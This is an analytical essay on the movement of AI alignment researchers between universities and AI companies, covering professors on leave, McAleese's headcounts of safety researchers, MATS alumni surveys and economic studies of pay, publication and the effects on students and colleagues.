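Two cases are too few to show how often people return. Both men also went to companies before AI agents did much of the labs' research, so a professor who returns to a university today gives up more than they did. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said that the university had signed an agreement with Anthropic in the summer to give students and professors access to Claude, but that this was not enough for research on AI and the costs are rising.

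Soule also thinks universities can still give researchers more freedom than the labs can to spend a long time on a question without pressure for commercial results. That should appeal especially to theorists. Researchers have worked on the off-switch problem for over a decade, which is longer than most product teams would wait.

Most of the people Gonzalez's prediction covers are still on leave. Someone who took leave from Stanford to join a company in July 2026 under the two-year rule would not have to choose between the two until mid-2028.

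How much their choices matter to alignment depends on what they worked on before. Imagine two professors on leave, one who already supervised alignment students and one from another field, as Aaronson was in 2022 and Tsimerman is now. Let r be the chance that each of them returns, and c the chance that the outsider, once back, supervises alignment students. On average, universities lose 1 − r alignment supervisors because the specialist may stay away, and gain rc because the outsider may take up the subject. The two effects cancel out when

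r = 1 ÷ (1 + c).

If c is one half, universities break even when r is two thirds. If Gonzalez is right that only a quarter return, universities lose 0.75 of a supervisor and gain 0.125 for each such pair, a net loss of about 0.6. More outsiders on leave for each specialist would improve the balance.

Other professors have tried to keep both jobs. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, many of the top corporate labs let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could keep teaching and training graduate students. Some professors told Fortune that this hadn't changed, but NYU's Bari thought such arrangements had declined as companies competed harder for talent.

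Several alignment researchers have combined university work with jobs at AI companies. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who works at OpenAI, taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. Roger Grosse combined his Toronto professorship with a job on Anthropic's alignment team. Anca Dragan, one of Chan's supervisors, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and kept her professorship at Berkeley.

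A course such as Barak's can reach dozens of students in one term, including some who had never considered the subject. But the supply of future supervisors depends more on how many new doctoral students each of these professors still takes on, which can't be inferred from a joint job title.

### The wave of 2026

AI professors began leaving for companies such as Google about fifteen years ago, when deep learning and self-driving cars took off. The pace rose again with generative AI, and Gonzalez says departures increased sharply in 2026. According to second-hand accounts, The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who left or went on leave that year, and more than 80 current or former professors at four companies.

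Those figures cover far more than alignment, and they mix resignations with leave. According to *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*, a Chinese report on why prominent people join AI labs, calling every such move a resignation makes the migration look more permanent than it is, because people also join on sabbatical, part-time or as visiting researchers. Its main example is Jelani Nelson, a Berkeley professor who stepped down as chair of electrical engineering and computer sciences to go on leave in industry. Anthropic confirmed that he had joined its pre-training team, according to the report. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, and the work mainly makes models more capable.

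The table separates safety posts from others. Some of these professors moved before 2026.

| Professor | University | Company | Work there | Position at the university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | NYU | Anthropic | Technical AI safety | Long-term leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI | Safety division | Leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | Not stated | Leave, then due to depart in autumn 2026 |
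| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic | Pre-training | Leave |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Anthropic | Economics of AI | Leave |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia | Anthropic | Economics of AI | Leave |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago | Google | Economics of AI | Leave |
| Aaron Chatterji | Duke | OpenAI | Chief economist | Leave |

Only Bowman and Tsimerman definitely took safety roles, and only Bowman had been running an alignment group. The economists study how AI will affect jobs, a subject on which the public and politicians are putting pressure on companies.

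The Information named four more computer scientists and other academics who had joined Meta, Anthropic or Google DeepMind by July. It does not describe any of their new jobs as safety work. One had supervised a Stanford student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that anyone can download and study. It was unclear whether he would continue to teach. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worries that such departures will weaken Western efforts to compete with China's open models.

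Alignment researchers at universities have their own reason to share her concern, because they need models whose inner workings they can examine, and most frontier labs keep theirs closed. If fewer professors build open models, academics who study alignment by experiment will have less to work with even if none of them leaves, though theorists will barely be affected.

The effect of the 22 departures on alignment depends on how many of those who left supervised alignment students, which cannot be determined from The Atlantic's total. In the illustrative field of 20 supervisors, losing one in a year would be a 5% departure rate, the lower rate in the earlier model, and losing five would be 25%.

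### Professors and students who stay

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIT, is still in academia, as a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, which teaches public policy. He thinks the labs' hiring also affects people who never leave. He told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. He argued that this alone can narrow what researchers study and which policies they recommend.

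Chan had noticed something similar among newcomers to the field, who turned to experiments partly because doing so might get them hired. Both men were reporting impressions from the same small community, and neither had compared researchers who wanted a lab job with those who did not.

Researchers who take company jobs may also lose some control over what they publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry, which he did not name, would not let them publish. He chairs a political fundraising committee backed by Anthropic and by employees of other AI firms, so he is not an obvious opponent of the industry. His examples were policy papers, which can embarrass an employer more easily than a theorem can, and Bowman and Burns both published important alignment work while working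 at companies. Across research more broadly, *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that academics who move permanently to industry publish 65% fewer papers a year.

In May 2026 Casper publicly promised never to work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some tie to the industry, and he wanted to be an expert with no such tie. He would still accept money from Anthropic or another lab if it came through a third party, because federal funding for science had become uncertain.

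## Headcounts of alignment researchers inside and outside universities

The most detailed public count of alignment researchers is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research in 2025, twice the 300 in his 2022 estimate. A little over one-fifth of the 2025 total worked at universities.

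### McAleese's list, sorted by employer

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, and then visited their websites. He calls each staffing figure an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He counted research on AI security and tests for dangerous capabilities as well as alignment.

McAleese's corrected list has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTEs. Removing three organisations that had closed by 2025 leaves 604. An earlier version, with one organisation listed twice, gave 620. McAleese sorted the organisations by topic, but the table below sorts them by employer.

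| Employer | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Two British government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Other companies, nonprofits and individuals | 332 | 55% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

The university figure comes from sixteen rows. The names, start dates and sizes are McAleese's.

| University group | Start | Main subject | FTEs |
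|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | Mixed | 1 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2016 | Mixed | 9 |
| David Krueger's group (Cambridge) | 2016 | Reinforcement learning | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Reinforcement learning | 10 |
| Scott Niekum's group (Massachusetts) | 2018 | Reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | Mixed | 20 |
| Sharon Li's group (Wisconsin) | 2020 | Language models | 10 |
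| Dawn Song's group | 2020 | Mixed | 5 |
| He He's group (NYU) | 2021 | Language models | 4 |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group (MIT) | 2021 | Language models | 10 |
| Tegmark Group | 2022 | Interpretability | 5 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | Interpretability | 12 |
| AI Safety Student Team (Harvard) | 2022 | Language models | 5 |
| Yaodong Yang's group (Peking) | 2022 | Language models | 10 |
| Vincent Conitzer's group | 2022 | Multi-agent alignment | 8 |
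| Shi Feng's group (George Washington) | 2024 | Language models | 3 |
| Total | | | 131 |

Two of these entries are doubtful. The Harvard team is a student organisation whose members are also studying for degrees. The Stanford center is the largest entry, but academic centers often list professors who spend only part of their time on the subject, so the count of 20 full-time people may be too high.

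Some entries for organisations outside universities are doubtful too. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* classes MATS, Constellation, Apart, LISA and PIBBSS as field-building organisations, which bring people into the field and support them. McAleese counts 83 FTEs at those five, a quarter of the "other" row, but some of those people must be running programs rather than doing research.

### University groups grew, but other employers grew faster

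Eight of the sixteen university groups were founded after 2020, and together they have 57 FTEs. Bowman's NYU group opened and closed in the same period. If departures have reduced the number of alignment researchers at universities, they have done so while professors were also starting new groups.

McAleese estimates that the field grew 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. His model's figure for 2015 was about 50 people. A reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30 doing this kind of work, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting researchers in the early years makes growth look slower. His two estimates of the field's size, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year.

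In 2022 he had assumed instead that each organisation began with one person and added staff steadily. The next table applies both assumptions to the organisations on his list that existed in 2020, including MIRI's technical program and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both of which later closed.

| | 2020, if sizes never changed | 2020, if each grew steadily from one person | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
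| Universities | 84 | about 36 | 131 |
| Other employers | 70 | about 44 | 473 |
| University share | 55% | 45% | 22% |

On either assumption, the universities' share of the field fell by at least half even though their staff grew. Most of the fall came from new employers, such as Anthropic (40 FTEs), the UK's AI Security Institute (50) and METR (31). When a software engineer leaves an ordinary technology company for METR, the universities' share falls even though no one has left a university.

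However, the list probably understates what universities lost, because McAleese compiled it in 2025 from organisations he could still find. If a professor had two alignment students in 2021 and then left for a company, there may have been no group page left to find. Failed start-ups may be missing too, but they usually leave more of a trace than a professor who changes subject.

### People the count missed

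Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with McAleese's figure of 30. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on safety and might have missed staff who work on it part-time.

Later figures suggest a much bigger gap. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. McAleese's figures were 15 for OpenAI and 85 for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

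Six months of hiring can explain some of the difference. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. But even at that rate, OpenAI would not have grown from 15 to 200 in six months, so the two counts must use different definitions. Mentat points out that Olson's estimate does not specify what counts as safety work. Safety work is also becoming harder to separate from other work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team once did most of Google's work on severe risks from its most capable models, but that this work now involves a huge number of teams across the company.

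In the discussion of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader who does technical safety research at a university made the opposite complaint: McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while many academics work on safety under other names. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American centers for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that he would have missed someone who goes by "LLM researcher" and spends half their time on alignment.

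Among the academics in the case histories, McAleese's list has no row for Aaronson's alignment group in Austin, Duvenaud or Grosse in Toronto, or Levinstein in Illinois. A search for organisations easily finds companies and nonprofits because they have names and websites, but it can easily miss a professor with three students.

Another reader noticed that McAleese keeps revising his figures for past years upward. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the present count may be too low by 50% to 100%. The error is probably smaller, because part of the revision came from the new assumption about past staffing.

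The university share depends heavily on which of these corrections one accepts. Each row below makes one change to the original list.

| Change | University FTEs | All FTEs | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 604 | 22% |
| Remove the Harvard student team | 126 | 599 | 21% |
| Remove the Stanford center | 111 | 584 | 19% |
| Remove the five field-building organisations | 131 | 521 | 25% |
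| Use Olson's figure for the labs | 131 | 892 | 15% |
| Add 50% to the field, all of them academics | 433 | 906 | 48% |

The last row is an extreme case, since some of the missing people surely work elsewhere. But people missing from the list could double the share, while the doubtful entries that are easy to spot change it by only a few percentage points. "About one in five" therefore describes the organisations McAleese found fairly well, but it is a much weaker estimate of where alignment research takes place.

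### How few of them are theorists

McAleese labels four organisations "agent foundations", all outside universities: MIRI, which had 10 FTEs before it ended its technical program, Dovetail (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). He labels ARC, which has 4 FTEs, "theoretical AI safety research". Excluding MIRI, these organisations have 12 FTEs, or 2% of the active total.

By these labels, the number of FTEs working on theory fell from 22 in 2023 to 12 in 2025, while the whole field grew by at least 20% each year. The fall is partly an artefact of the counting method, because the count dropped Garrabrant and Demski when they left MIRI, whether or not they kept working on theory.

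Under these labels, universities have no theorists, which cannot be right. Conitzer's group studies multi-agent alignment, which concerns how several AI systems and people cooperate or come into conflict. This work relies on game theory, as the off-switch papers do. Counting all 8 FTEs in this one group as theorists would raise the university share of theorists from zero to 40% (8 of 20).

Other theorists are counted within larger entries listed under different topics. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed under reinforcement learning, although Russell and Dragan, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, have both worked there. DeepMind is listed under miscellaneous research, but Shah and Farquhar report that their team proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. They also describe theoretical work on debate between AIs, in which one side tries to win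 by breaking an easy question into many hard ones.

Labels therefore cannot show whether most alignment theorists work inside or outside universities, but they suggest that the total is small, perhaps a few dozen people.

### What happens to people who train outside universities

MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for about ten weeks, is one of the few organisations that have surveyed their former participants about what they did next. Its 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control (methods for keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

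The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. About 56 of the 72 respondents (78%) were in alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field probably answer its surveys less often, so the reported 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

These categories do not separate universities from other employers, so a doctoral student with an alignment thesis could have chosen either. In the written answers, people described moving in both directions. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser was going to offer a course on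 safety.

MATS has since published one figure for doctorates. Some participants stay for a four-month extension, and MATS contacted those from the spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Of the 18 who responded, four (22%) were pursuing a PhD, six (33%) were doing independent research and three (17%) had no job. With so few replies, the true share in PhDs could plausibly be from 6% to 48%. The figure also combines people who had just started a PhD with people who had gone back to one.

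The same MATS follow-up found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab's safety staff and had done so, though one person did join a lab in another technical role. Two people who had wanted to enter or continue a PhD were doing so. For this group, a place in a PhD program seems to have been easier to get than a safety job at a lab, which complicates the idea that companies are pulling everyone out of universities.

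Later figures are less informative about universities. MATS advertises that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and every employer it names is outside a university. MATS (2026) analysed a newer survey with 123 respondents and listed academia as a type of employer, but gave no separate figure for it. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

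MATS may affect the university route into alignment research mainly by offering an alternative to it. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% of MATS fellows already have PhDs and 20% have no bachelor's degree. He still recommends that many people stay in academia and finish a PhD, because applicants with research experience do much better. He also said that supervision at companies can be thin, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. A professor with 18 doctoral students would struggle to meet each of them for an hour every other week, as Gleave recommends, and a manager has other duties too.

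According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications to the training program MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grows 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple. A university that loses an alignment student to a company therefore has many possible replacements, provided it still has someone to supervise them.

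### Why a headcount cannot count departures

A headcount records a stock, the number of people in place on a given day. Departures are a flow, the number who leave over a period. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

people at the end = people at the start + arrivals − departures.

Comparing headcounts from two years shows only the difference between arrivals and departures. On McAleese's assumption that the size of each group stayed constant, university groups had a total of 84 FTEs in 2020 and 131 in 2025. That rise of 47 could reflect 47 arrivals and no departures, or 147 arrivals and 100 departures.

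Even an accurate count of departures would not be enough, because doctoral students are supposed to leave. The two hypothetical fields below have the same headcount at the start and end of a year.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 |
| New doctoral students | 25 | 25 |
| Students who graduate and go | 20 | 8 |
| Students who leave without a degree | 0 | 12 |
| People at the end | 105 | 105 |

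Both fields grow by 5%, but field A has produced 20 people who could apply for a professorship and field B has produced 8. In the earlier model of supervisors, this difference determines whether a field can replace its professors, but headcounts don't show it.

A count such as McAleese's captures little of what the case histories describe. It records Bowman's move to Anthropic only as the closure of a group with 5 FTEs. It would miss Tsimerman's leave, because he was not on the list, and would show his arrival at OpenAI as growth without showing where he came from.

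*Where do AI safety fellows go?* comes closest to a record of moves. Its author looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 12% had done another fellowship before and 11% did another after. A preliminary check with AI tools suggested that around 80% were still in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The author warns that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and a reader pointed out that the dataset has 218 MATS alumni while MATS claims 446. People who have left the field have less reason to mention an old fellowship, so the 80% figure may be too high.

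LinkedIn profiles usually also give degree dates, so someone could use the same data to count how many fellows left a PhD unfinished. The author lists academic background among the questions for future study. But a dataset of fellows leaves out anyone who went straight from a university to a company, as Burns and Levinstein did.

A proper record would start from the universities. Researchers could take everyone who was working on alignment at a university on a fixed date, including those with other job titles, and follow all of them every year. For each person they would need to know:

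- whether they were a student, a postdoctoral researcher or a professor, and whom they supervised
- whether they graduated, resigned, went on leave or returned, and when
- whether they worked on theory before the move and after it
- who, if anyone, took their place

They would also need to record new arrivals and follow a comparison group, such as doctoral students in other parts of machine learning. If those students leave for companies just as often, the losses have little to do with alignment.

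Such a record would soon be useful for the field as a whole. Of 131 people, about 20 would leave in three years at a departure rate of 5% a year, and about 31 would leave at 8%. If 20 departures were expected, there would be only about a one in a hundred chance of seeing 31 or more. The record would be much less useful for professors. Among 20 supervisors, the same two rates would mean 10 or 16 departures over a decade, and if 10 were expected, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing 16 or more. By the time the figures were clear, most of the students those professors might have taught would have finished their training elsewhere.

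## Large studies of scientists who leave universities

Economists have followed tens of thousands of AI researchers from job to job, but nobody has done this for alignment researchers specifically. Other researchers have studied the students and colleagues whom scientists leave behind. Unlike case histories and headcounts, these studies can measure how often people leave and how much less they publish afterwards. Few of the people studied work on alignment, and even fewer work on alignment theory.

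### AI researchers in US payroll records

For *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, Ufuk Akcigit and three other economists linked researchers who had published scientific papers to their US Census Bureau employment records, which showed the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Most earlier studies relied on surveys or publications. Researchers who stop publishing after they leave a university drop out of publication data but remain in employment records.

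Akcigit and colleagues distinguished between people with the same name by searching for authors living near the institution printed on a paper, then checking which of them the institution had employed within two years of publication. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation. They defined "industry" as any employer other than a university, college or similar school, so moves to Google, a hospital or MIRI all count as moves to industry.

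The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but the number at universities also grew. Universities employed about 3,800 of the AI researchers in the sample around 2000 and about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. McAleese's much smaller count of safety researchers has the same pattern. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, and universities still produced about two-thirds.

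The records also measure departures directly. The table gives the share of AI researchers at universities who moved to industry each year.

| Age | Start of the records | Around 2010 | Around 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

At 6.6% a year, about 29% of a group of young researchers would leave within five years, compared with 20% at the 2010 rate. At 1.1% a year, a group of older researchers would take about twenty years to lose 20%, so established professors rarely left until 2021.

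Some of the younger people counted as leaving universities had graduated. A doctoral student who has published a paper and earns a wage as a teaching assistant counts as a university researcher, so taking a company job after the degree counts as an exit. The exit rate does not separate these graduates from students who quit partway through.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. They built a model from nearly seven million papers. According to Schneier on Security, the model showed that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as those ten years in with average citations.

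In the payroll records, about 70% of the people who moved to industry were still in industry five years later, so at most about 30% had gone back to a university. In the earlier example of two professors on leave, universities broke even only if two-thirds returned. Professors on leave may return more often than the average leaver, because they have a post to return to.

### The pay gap

Pay rose fastest for the best-paid people in industry. The figures below are the yearly earnings, in 2015 dollars, that put an AI researcher in the top 1% or top 10% of earners in each sector.

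| | Universities, 2001 | Industry, 2001 | Universities, 2021 | Industry, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $301,000 | $595,000 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 10% | $183,500 | $236,300 | $185,700 | $517,300 |

For the top 1%, the gap grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. For the top 10%, it grew from about $53,000 to $332,000. The true gap is probably larger, because payroll records omit stock options that employees have not yet exercised.

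These figures compare different people, so they do not show what a particular professor would gain by moving. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that gain separately and found that three years after leaving a university for industry, AI researchers had gained 63% in pay relative to those who had moved to another university. Among scientists in general, the gain was 23%.

Schneier on Security cites evidence that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for comparable jobs that forbid it. If alignment researchers are similar, a company that lets them publish can hire them for lower salaries, and more of their work stays public.

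The pay figures are least useful for theorists who joined nonprofits such as MIRI, which could not have paid many people $1.94 million.

### How many fewer papers leavers write

The 65% fall in papers after a permanent move to industry is relative to people who changed universities. Akcigit and colleagues chose that comparison because people who never change jobs may differ in many ways from people who do. They compared researchers of the same age and in the same field over the same years, in four steps:

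1. Find people who had worked at universities for four years and then changed employer. Some went to industry and stayed there for at least four years, and others went to another university.
2. Take each person's output two years before the move as the starting point. The economists left out the final year before the move, when looking for a job may disrupt someone's work.
3. Work out how each group's output changed in proportion to its own starting point.
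4. Divide the leavers' change by the change among those who stayed in universities.

At the starting point, people who would later leave universities published an average of 2.09 papers a year, and those who would later change universities published an average of 3.39. The estimates exclude this gap because they compare only how each group's output changed. The third column below shows what the estimates would mean for an average leaver if the output of people who changed universities stayed constant.

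| Time | Fall relative to people who changed universities | Papers a year by an average leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0% | 2.09 |
| Year of the move | 25% | 1.56 |
| One year later | 49% | 1.06 |
| Two years later | 59% | 0.85 |
| Three years later | 65% | 0.74 |

If the people who changed universities had instead raised their output by 20%, the same 65% would mean that leavers wrote 0.89 papers a year. Growth in the comparison group can therefore explain part of the measured fall.

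The comparison assumes that leavers' output would have followed the same path as the others' if they had stayed in a university. The two groups' output had changed roughly in parallel before the move, which supports this. But someone who has lost interest in writing papers has less reason to look for another university job, and would have published less anywhere. Some of the 65% may reflect that loss of interest rather than company secrecy or a change of duties.

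The requirement of four years in industry also excludes people who return sooner, such as a professor who, like Aaronson, goes back after two years at a company. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the downsides of a short leave.

Scientists who left universities patented more as they published less. Their patenting rate, which averaged 0.06 a year before leaving, rose more than sixfold relative to the comparison group. Patents are a poor measure of the work alignment theorists do instead of writing papers, because nobody can patent a theorem about idealised agents.

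### Accepted and rejected authors

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) asked whether companies and universities want the same people. They matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science papers to online career profiles. Their "top firms" were Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in this group.

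Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% held tenure-track posts three years later and 5% worked at one of the six companies. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. If each professor graduates 0.4 students a year, as in the earlier model of supervisors, an 11-point fall in the share who become professors slows growth by 4.4 percentage points a year. The rise in departures among researchers aged 40 and over, from 0.6% to 1.1%, slows growth by only half a point. The comparison is rough because the number of new PhDs was also growing and some graduates may have wanted a university post but failed to get one.

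Researchers who published at AI conferences were more likely than others to join these companies, but this does not show that their papers got them hired, because ambitious researchers may both publish more and prefer industry. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected papers and reviewers' scores public. They looked at authors who first submitted there between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work at one of the six companies. ICLR accepted papers by 5,826 of these authors and rejected those of 11,963.

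Acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline. In a 2014 experiment at another leading AI conference, a second set of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first set had accepted. Researchers can therefore use rejected authors with good papers to estimate roughly what would have happened to accepted authors if their papers had been rejected.

Most rejected papers, however, were much weaker than the accepted ones. The economists therefore gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled accepted ones. A rejected author with an estimated chance of acceptance p counted as p ÷ (1 − p) people, so one with a 75% chance counted as three people and one with a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a person. After weighting, the two groups had the same average age, education and job history, and their papers had the same typical score from reviewers.

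An accepted paper raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The economists put the effect at 2 to 6 points across methods. It was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for other academics. Even after weighting, the groups differed slightly in their papers' average scores, so better work may explain a little of the effect.

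The benefit also differed by sex. Among students and postdocs, acceptance helped men get jobs at the six companies but did not help them get tenure-track posts. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points over the next two years but had no lasting effect on their chance of a job at the companies.

Companies therefore appear to use conference peer review, much of it done by academics, to decide whom to recruit. An alignment student who gets an experiment into ICLR becomes easier for a large company to notice. A theorist who posts a proof on a forum doesn't get this advantage, although a specialised employer may still see the proof, as MIRI did with Garrabrant's results.

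### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared people who moved to the six companies with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, those at the companies were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the new professors. The fall was 46% for papers at AI conferences and about 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. From these estimates, Miserocchi and colleagues calculated that the moves reduced the number of published papers by about 1,050 a year in AI and 1,978 a year in the rest of computer science.

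They treat the total cautiously. Some researchers may have published unusually many papers before the move in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the later fall. Others had been publishing more each year and might have continued at a university, which would make the loss larger than it looks.

Universities also fill many of the posts that these researchers turn down. If the person hired instead is nearly as productive, their papers replace much of what the public lost, though not necessarily in the same specialty.

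The studies' findings differ on the quality of the work scientists publish after leaving. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six companies became more likely to write highly cited AI papers and less likely to write highly cited papers in other areas. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that work after a move tended to be less novel and have less impact. Both could be right if a move raises citations only temporarily, as Jurowetzki and others reported in an earlier study.

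For alignment theory, which subjects lose papers matters more than how many papers are lost. Within AI, publication fell least in research on language, where companies have the greatest advantage in data and computing power. The economists suspect, but have not yet tested, that companies will neglect work whose commercial value is distant or uncertain, such as the theory behind "black-box" models.

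Akcigit and colleagues also suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term research on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect because of commercial incentives. Their payroll data cannot be used to test that either.

### Students left behind

A professor who leaves also teaches less or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 70 kept a university affiliation, so the study includes some divided jobs of the kind now common among alignment researchers. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018.

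For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and counted the graduates who later founded AI companies. An increase of one standard deviation in departures of tenured professors (about two percentage points a year) was associated with about 5% fewer AI founders. A similar increase four to six years before a founder graduated was associated with about 20% less early funding for the founder's company.

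The departures had no measurable effect on the number of graduates who founded other software companies, which should also have fallen if a local recession had driven out professors and discouraged founders. To test whether the best students had gone elsewhere, Gofman and Jin checked where 424 winners of prestigious AI fellowships had enrolled for their doctorates and found no drop in enrollment after professors left.

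The best explanation they found is that good students kept arriving but learned less. The harm was concentrated among students with a master's degree or PhD, at universities with top-ten computer science departments, and after the loss of professors who worked on deep learning. Deep learning was then a new specialty that few people could teach well, as alignment theory is now.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied the doctoral students of mathematicians in Nazi Germany, a group much closer to students of alignment theory. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the regime dismissed about 18% of the country's mathematics professors, including some of the most eminent, in 1933 and 1934.

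The Nazi government dismissed the professors because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome, not because their students were doing badly. Some departments lost famous mathematicians while others lost nobody. Waldinger could therefore separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. Students in all the departments lived under the same dictatorship, so its general effects should not explain differences between departments.

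The quality of the professors mattered a great deal. An increase of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much departments differ, had these effects on a student:

| Outcome | Increase in the chance |
|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | 13 percentage points |
| Becoming a full professor | 10 percentage points |
| Ever having work cited | 16 percentage points |

Students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals, Times Higher Education reports.

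The ten-point drop in students' chances of becoming professors is the most worrying effect for a small field, because when a good supervisor leaves, the remaining students become less likely to supervise anyone themselves. The supervisor model leaves this out, since in it the share of graduates who become supervisors does not depend on who taught them.

Like alignment theorists, the mathematicians Waldinger studied proved theorems in small communities and learned largely from a supervisor. But a professor whom the Nazis had driven abroad could do little for a student in Göttingen. Losing a supervisor probably has a smaller effect today, because a professor on leave at Anthropic can meet a student in New York by video every week, provided the professor still has the time and the employer's permission to discuss the work.

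### Colleagues left behind

Established scientists coped much better. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) used the same dismissals to study the professors who had stayed in Germany. The quality of the other scientists in their department did not affect how much they published, but the quality of their co-authors had a strong effect. Waldinger's explanation is that students depend on the people around them because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere.

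Departments still produced less, because they had lost the work of the people who left. According to Clarivate, Waldinger found in later research on wartime damage that losing scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as comparable damage to its buildings, and that the effect lasted for decades.

Other economists have studied scientists' sudden deaths, which are unrelated to their job prospects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

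If the same held in alignment theory, a professor's move to a company would do most harm to co-authors, whatever their university, and little to colleagues in the same department who worked on something else. The harm should also be smaller than after a death, because the professor and co-authors can continue to write together if the company allows it.

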